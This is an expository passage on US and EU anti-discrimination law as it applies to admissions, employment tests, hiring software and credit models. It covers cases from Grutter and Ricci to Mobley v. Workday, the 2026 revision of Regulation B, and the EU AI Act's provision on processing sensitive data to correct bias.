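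Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) comes close to the reasoning behind a patronizing equilibrium. The University of Michigan Law School considered race in admissions. According to Thomas, it routinely rejected white applicants who scored between 163 and 167 on the LSAT, while Black applicants who scored above 155 were nearly certain to be admitted. He argued that a Black applicant who expected to reach 155 therefore had little reason to keep studying, and that the preference might stop the gap in scores from closing.

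Thomas conceded it was "far from certain" that applicants respond this way. His argument also leaves out people who might study harder because the preference gives them a realistic chance of admission, as most disadvantaged students did in Cotton, Hickman and Price's experiment.

The majority in *Grutter* upheld the admissions policy because of the educational benefits of a diverse student body, but insisted that racial preferences must eventually end. Justice O'Connor wrote that the Court expected them to be unnecessary by 2028, 25 years after the decision. She gave no model or forecast for that number. Justice Thomas treated the 25 years as a deadline, though others read the passage as expressing a hope.

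In 2003, the US Supreme Court said it expected racial preferences in university admissions to be unnecessary by 2028. It ruled against them earlier, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), holding that the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful, partly because neither had a meaningful end point. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the Black share of students admitted to Harvard had stayed between 10.0% and 11.7% for the classes of 2009 to 2018, and took this as a sign that the university was aiming for a fixed balance. The figures don't show whether the preference was preserving a gap in qualifications, because the share would look steady if Harvard held it constant for any reason.

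Justice Jackson, dissenting in the North Carolina case, made a broader version of the argument from *Griggs*. She wrote that if colleges have to ignore race, "it will take longer for racism to leave us." She and Thomas made opposite predictions about the same policy. The Court did not need to decide which was right, because it ruled on what the Constitution and Title VI, the law on discrimination in federally funded programmes, allow.

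The decision did not rule out race-based measures that remedy specific, identified instances of illegal discrimination. A general claim that past discrimination still holds a group back is not enough to justify them.

It also did not overrule *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), which concerns private employers. At a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Louisiana, 5 of 273 skilled craft workers were Black, although Black people made up 39% of the local workforce. Kaiser and the union reserved half the places in a new training programme for Black employees until the Black share of craft workers matched that of the local workforce. The Court held that Title VII permitted the plan, partly because it was temporary and did not require the company to dismiss white workers. The plan addressed a gap in skills by teaching people the job, so it avoided the main danger in Coate and Loury's model, which is that people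 can get a job without needing to learn it.

### When correcting a gap is itself unlawful

An employer that sees a gap in test results between groups may want to adjust the scores, as the US government once did on a large scale. Its employment service used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which jobseekers to refer to employers, and in the 1980s many state offices reported each person's result as a percentile within a racial or ethnic group. If a Black applicant and a white applicant both scored 300, and that was higher than 80% of Black test-takers and 45% of white ones, the office would report 80 for the Black applicant and 45 for the white applicant.

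If an employer then interviews everyone with a reported score above 70, it interviews the top 30% of each group, so scoring within groups produces demographic parity. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the practice in 1989 and supported adjusting scores. The test predicted job performance only modestly, and the racial gap in scores was much larger than the gap in performance, so using unadjusted scores would screen out a larger share of capable Black workers than of capable white workers. The committee also described an adjustment based on performance that would give equally capable workers the same chance of referral, which comes close to equal opportunity.

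The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so an employer can be liable if a test excludes too many members of a group. The employer may not fix the problem by changing their scores.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) extended the difficulty to discarding a test altogether. In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion:

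| Exam | White: passed / took | Black: passed / took | Hispanic: passed / took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 / 43 (58%) | 6 / 19 (32%) | 3 / 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 / 25 (64%) | 3 / 8 (38%) | 3 / 8 (38%) |

Because the city had to choose among the highest scorers, no Black candidate could have won any of the 15 vacant posts. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued.

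The Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that discarding the results because of the racial gap was disparate treatment, and that an employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. A large gap alone does not meet this standard. The employer also needs strong evidence that the test was not related to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid test with less unequal results.

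Justice Scalia agreed with the result but warned in a separate opinion that disparate impact law might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it pushes employers to make decisions based on racial outcomes. The Court has not adopted that view.

### Adjusting a hiring model

*Ricci* distinguishes between designing a test and changing the consequences once people have taken it. The Court said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It also suggested that reweighting the written and oral parts of the New Haven exams after seeing the results could break the 1991 ban on altering scores. Neither the decision nor the ban mentions machine learning, so applying them to hiring software requires some guesswork:

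| Change to a hiring model | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Before use, the employer removes irrelevant inputs or collects better data | Resembles the test design that *Ricci* allows |
| Before use, the employer trains the model to reduce racial gaps, then applies one formula to everyone | Unsettled, because race influences the formula but not the treatment of any one applicant directly |
| The employer sets separate cut-offs or adds points by race | Unlawful under the 1991 ban if the model counts as an employment test |
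| The employer rejects a finished ranking because of its racial make-up | Unlawful under *Ricci* without strong evidence of disparate impact liability |
| The employer replaces the model for future applicants | Safer than changing a finished ranking, but courts may ask why the employer did it |

Many of the remedies in the dynamic models fall in the third row. Zhang and colleagues' separate cut-offs, Raab and Liu's gradual adjustments and most ways of enforcing demographic parity all require the employer to hold different groups to different scores. Li and colleagues' exploring model gave a bonus to applicants with unfamiliar profiles, which looks easier to defend, but its main version used race, ethnicity and sex to judge who was unfamiliar. Without those inputs, the model chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

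The legal distinction also works poorly for feedback loops. Before using a model, an employer may not know how people will respond to it or what the next batch of records will look like. The employer can see that the model is locking in a gap only after using it, when correcting it carries more legal risk. An employer could reduce that risk by deciding in advance when it will review and retrain the model, and on what grounds.

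In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court made it easier for members of majority groups in some parts of the country to challenge such corrections. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that her employer had passed her over for promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Some federal courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to show extra "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. It did not decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination or whether any diversity programme was lawful.

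*Mobley v. Workday* tests how disparate impact law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He alleges the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claims together. Workday had said in a filing that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

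These rulings decided whether the claims could proceed, without finding that the software discriminates. The case matters for lock-in because many employers use the same supplier and may all reject the same people, as banks may when they rely on the same sparse credit files.

### What lenders may know about their applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age in 1976, along with income from public assistance. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the act through rules called Regulation B.

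Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for mortgages, where the government requires lenders to collect and report such data, and for tests that lenders run on themselves. Other lenders usually have to estimate race from names and addresses if they want to look for gaps between groups. They may not use the estimates to decide on a loan, even where a model that ignores race or sex is less accurate for one group. Kelley and colleagues and Coots and colleagues both found cases of this.

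The rules for age are different. A lender may use it in a statistically sound scoring system as long as the system does not count old age against an applicant. Regulation B requires lenders to recheck such systems regularly, for example by looking at how many borrowers in each score band have fallen behind on payments. These checks can show that a score no longer predicts default among borrowers, but not that it underrates people the lender refuses, because those people have no loan to repay.

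### The search for less discriminatory models

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact claims. A practice that met a legitimate business need could still break the law if the lender could reasonably have met that need equally well with less unequal results. This gave lenders a reason to look for alternative models.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and 5% of approved borrowers are expected to default. The lender trains 200 variations of the model by removing some variables and changing the weights of others. One variation approves 59% of A and 47% of B, with 5.1% expected to default. The lender can adopt it at little cost and apply the same formula to every applicant. If the lender keeps the original, a plaintiff can point to the alternative.

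Such a search can narrow an approval gap that serves no purpose. But a lender that estimates defaults only from past borrowers faces the selective labels problem. The calculation also leaves out the effect on borrowers' later credit scores. Among models that are about equally profitable, the one with the smallest approval gap may not leave group B best off.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gave the first detailed account of how lenders handle fair lending. The researchers, some of them from the advocacy and research group Upturn, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers from across the industry. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, and almost all believed they had to test their models for discrimination.

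Lenders typically begin by rating the risk of each model, and they examine models that directly affect consumers more closely. Staff then check whether any variable is a protected trait or an obvious stand-in for one. They judge whether the variable has a sensible connection with repayment and measure how closely it tracks race or sex. These steps are common, but lenders differ widely in how they test for disparate impact and how hard they search for better models.

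Black and colleagues found that supervision was the main reason for this work. Bank examiners can visit a lender and inspect its models even if nobody has complained, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission mostly waits for a worker to file a complaint. A rejected applicant rarely knows how an employer's software treated other people, so a system that depends on complaints is likely to miss many problems that an examiner would find.

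The interviews also showed that how much a fair lending team achieved often depended on commercial pressures, uncertainty about what regulators wanted, and lawyers' worries that fixing a disparity might itself be illegal. The researchers found many participants through their own contacts, and people may describe their own work favorably. The study shows that regulation led lenders to test their models, but it did not measure whether approval gaps narrowed, so it does not show that the tests helped borrowers.

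### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB proposed to rewrite three parts of Regulation B in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final rule almost unchanged. The main changes appear in the text of CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026):

| Subject | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral practices with unequal effects | Could be unlawful without sufficient business need | Lawful unless the lender uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait, intending to help or hurt a group |
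| Discouraging people from applying | Covered acts and practices as well as statements | Covers only words and images |
| Special purpose credit programmes at for-profit lenders | Could select people by race, colour, national origin or sex | May not use these traits |

#### Disparate impact

The CFPB bases the first change mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Court held that this wording covers disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to "discriminate" based on certain traits and has no similar phrase about effects.

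Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB replied that a committee report cannot add to the text Congress enacted.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act permits disparate impact claims. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that the act prohibits disparate impact. The CFPB's account is less favourable to such claims. It says that two federal appeals courts have allowed them with little analysis, and two others have assumed without deciding that the act permits them. It lists no appeals court that has rejected them.

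The agency also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies and deters them from trying new methods that might extend credit to more people. It cites *Students for Fair Admissions* and Scalia's opinion in *Ricci* for the concern that balancing outcomes by race could be unconstitutional, but does not conclude that disparate impact law is unconstitutional. Opponents answered that lending differs from college admissions because approving one borrower need not mean refusing another.

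The CFPB acknowledges that the new rule may make some people more likely to be refused credit or to pay more for it. It expects the harm to be limited because the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and some state laws also prohibit disparate impact. Those laws give lenders a reason to keep testing for disparate impact. Several lenders' groups wanted the agency to confirm that lenders could continue estimating applicants' race for these tests, but the agency declined to add that assurance to the rule.

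#### Discouragement

A lender can affect who applies as well as whom it approves. The old rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act barred lenders from discouraging applications on the basis of a protected trait, and regulators had applied it to decisions such as where a bank opened branches or advertised. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in *CFPB v. Townstone Financial* that the act allows the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to protect people who have not yet applied.

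The new rule still protects them, but only against words and images that a lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. The choice of where to open a branch no longer counts as discouragement. Advertising aimed at one group no longer counts either, because the rule now specifies that encouraging one group cannot discourage another.

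The CFPB argues that the old interpretation restricted lenders' speech and ordinary business decisions, and that lenders can now direct encouragement at any group, including people who have had little access to credit. It acknowledges that some people may never hear about a loan, and that elderly, minority and low-income customers rely more on branches than others do.

This change could strengthen the sampling loop that Pagan and colleagues describe. People who never apply leave no record with the lender, so its next model is trained on less data about people like them. An analysis of approval rates would also miss the problem, because it includes only people who applied. The Community Reinvestment Act still gives banks duties to poorer areas, but it does not cover independent mortgage companies.

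#### Special purpose credit programmes

Under the old rule, a for-profit lender could create a programme for a group that would otherwise get credit on worse terms, if a written plan identified the group and explained how the programme would work. The new rule requires the lender to show that the group would not get the credit at all, and bans race, colour, national origin and sex as conditions for joining.

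A programme may still select people by religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance. But the lender must provide evidence for each participant that, without the programme, the trait would keep that person from getting the credit. Consumer groups objected that a lender could meet this condition only by admitting that it would otherwise break the law.

Supporters of race-based lending programmes and the CFPB disagree about what the programmes are supposed to correct. Supporters told the agency that past exclusion from housing and government-backed loans left Black families with less wealth, and that ordinary lending standards perpetuate that disadvantage. The CFPB asks whether lenders today would refuse people because of their race. It finds no evidence of any market where people could not get credit for that reason, and concludes that 50 years of anti-discrimination law have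 changed lending enough to make the programmes unnecessary. On this view, a racial gap that persists because of low wealth or a thin credit file does not justify selecting borrowers by race, even if discrimination caused it.

Lenders can still address those causes directly. The CFPB confirms that a programme needs no special exemption if it is open to people of every race and its conditions are not a disguised way of selecting by race. A bank could therefore offer loans to people with little credit history or to everyone in a low-income area. Researchers could still use such a programme to run the randomised study of borrowers' scores that current research lacks.

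The ban's effect also depends on how common the programmes were. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, acquired about 15,000 special purpose mortgages in 2023, or 0.8% of their total. A consumer group put the number at 57,282 for 2022 to 2024, with $81.9 million in subsidies, or about $1,430 per loan. The programmes were probably too small to widen or narrow national gaps much, although they may have mattered a great deal to participants.

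Regulation B has long required a lender to state how long such a programme will last or when the lender will review the need for it, and the new rule keeps this requirement. Like the Court in *Grutter*, the regulation treats a preference as something that should end once it is no longer needed. But it does not require the lender to track participants' credit scores, which would show whether the need had passed.

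### Lawsuits and other agencies

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The first, in the federal court for the District of Columbia, asks the court to vacate it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* covers the second, which the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, while the rule was still in effect. In announcing that suit, Rouzer argued that the old protections had reduced discrimination and helped more people buy homes and start businesses.

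If the plaintiffs win because the CFPB misread the act, disparate impact claims will return to Regulation B. If the CFPB wins, private borrowers may still try to bring such claims under the act itself, because courts ultimately decide what the act means.

Other federal agencies have also moved away from disparate impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to stop using it as far as the law allows. That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. By August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit act against many nonbank lenders, had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

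The CFPB has withdrawn its 2020 advice on setting up special purpose programmes, calling it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The advice appears to have had an effect, since few programmes existed before it and several large lenders started one afterwards.

Black and colleagues found that supervision was the main reason lenders tested their models. If they are right, ending these examinations may matter as much as changing the rule. Private lawsuits are a weaker substitute because borrowers can't inspect a lender's model before they sue.

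### State and European law

States can enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary staff decisions. It also alleged that one model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. No court ruled on these allegations.

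Lenders' use of college default rates could plausibly cause lock-in. A graduate who would have repaid may be refused a cheaper loan because earlier students from the same college defaulted, and so keep paying a higher interest rate. If the higher payments cause more of these graduates to default, the college's default rate rises, which hurts later applicants.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As enacted, it required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, including hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Many of the companies using AI also had to assess their systems every year. Yearly checks are better suited to finding feedback than a single test before launch. In August 2025, legislators failed to agree on changes to the law's substance and instead postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

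The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the shortage of group data. It treats most software for recruitment and for judging individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers must protect the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

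This permission covers detecting and correcting bias. Whether a correction may favour one group still depends on EU discrimination law, which treats positive action strictly. The permission also does not require providers to use a particular measure of fairness, so a company could collect ethnic data and then apply what Wachter and colleagues call a bias-preserving metric.

The main duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for recruitment and credit software until as late as December 2027. It also proposed letting more companies process sensitive data to correct bias, including companies that use AI systems developed by others.

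### The evidence behind the decisions

None of the holdings described here depends on a dynamic model of fairness or on a field study of what happens after an intervention ends. In *Griggs*, the Court used census figures and pass rates to show that a neutral requirement excluded Black workers. In *Ricci*, both sides accepted that there was a racial gap in the test results and argued about whether it justified discarding the results. In *Grutter*, Thomas described a feedback effect, but he supported his argument with one school's admissions figures, which show the incentive but not how anyone responded to it.

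Miller found that former federal contractors kept increasing the Black share of their staff after their duties under Executive Order 11246 lapsed, which is relevant to whether temporary measures can produce lasting gains. But the Supreme Court requires only that a programme have an end point, not evidence about whether the gap will remain after it ends.

The CFPB came somewhat closer to using this research. A footnote in the rule cites Phelps and Arrow, but only to summarise a commenter's warning that lenders might engage in more statistical discrimination. The agency also cites a field experiment and a study of lending decisions when discussing its own change to the discouragement rule. Both examine whether mortgage lenders treat groups differently, and neither tests the effects of a fairness rule over time.

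The agency says it lacks the data to estimate most of the rule's effects. It therefore relies on general economic reasoning to predict that lower compliance costs may make loans cheaper, and on industry comments for the claim that disparate impact liability deters lenders from expanding credit. Researchers could test that claim by comparing changes in approvals and defaults after July 2026 for mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act still covers, with those for car loans or credit cards, which it generally does not. They would have to estimate the race of most car-loan and credit-card applicants, because Regulation B still forbids lenders to ask.
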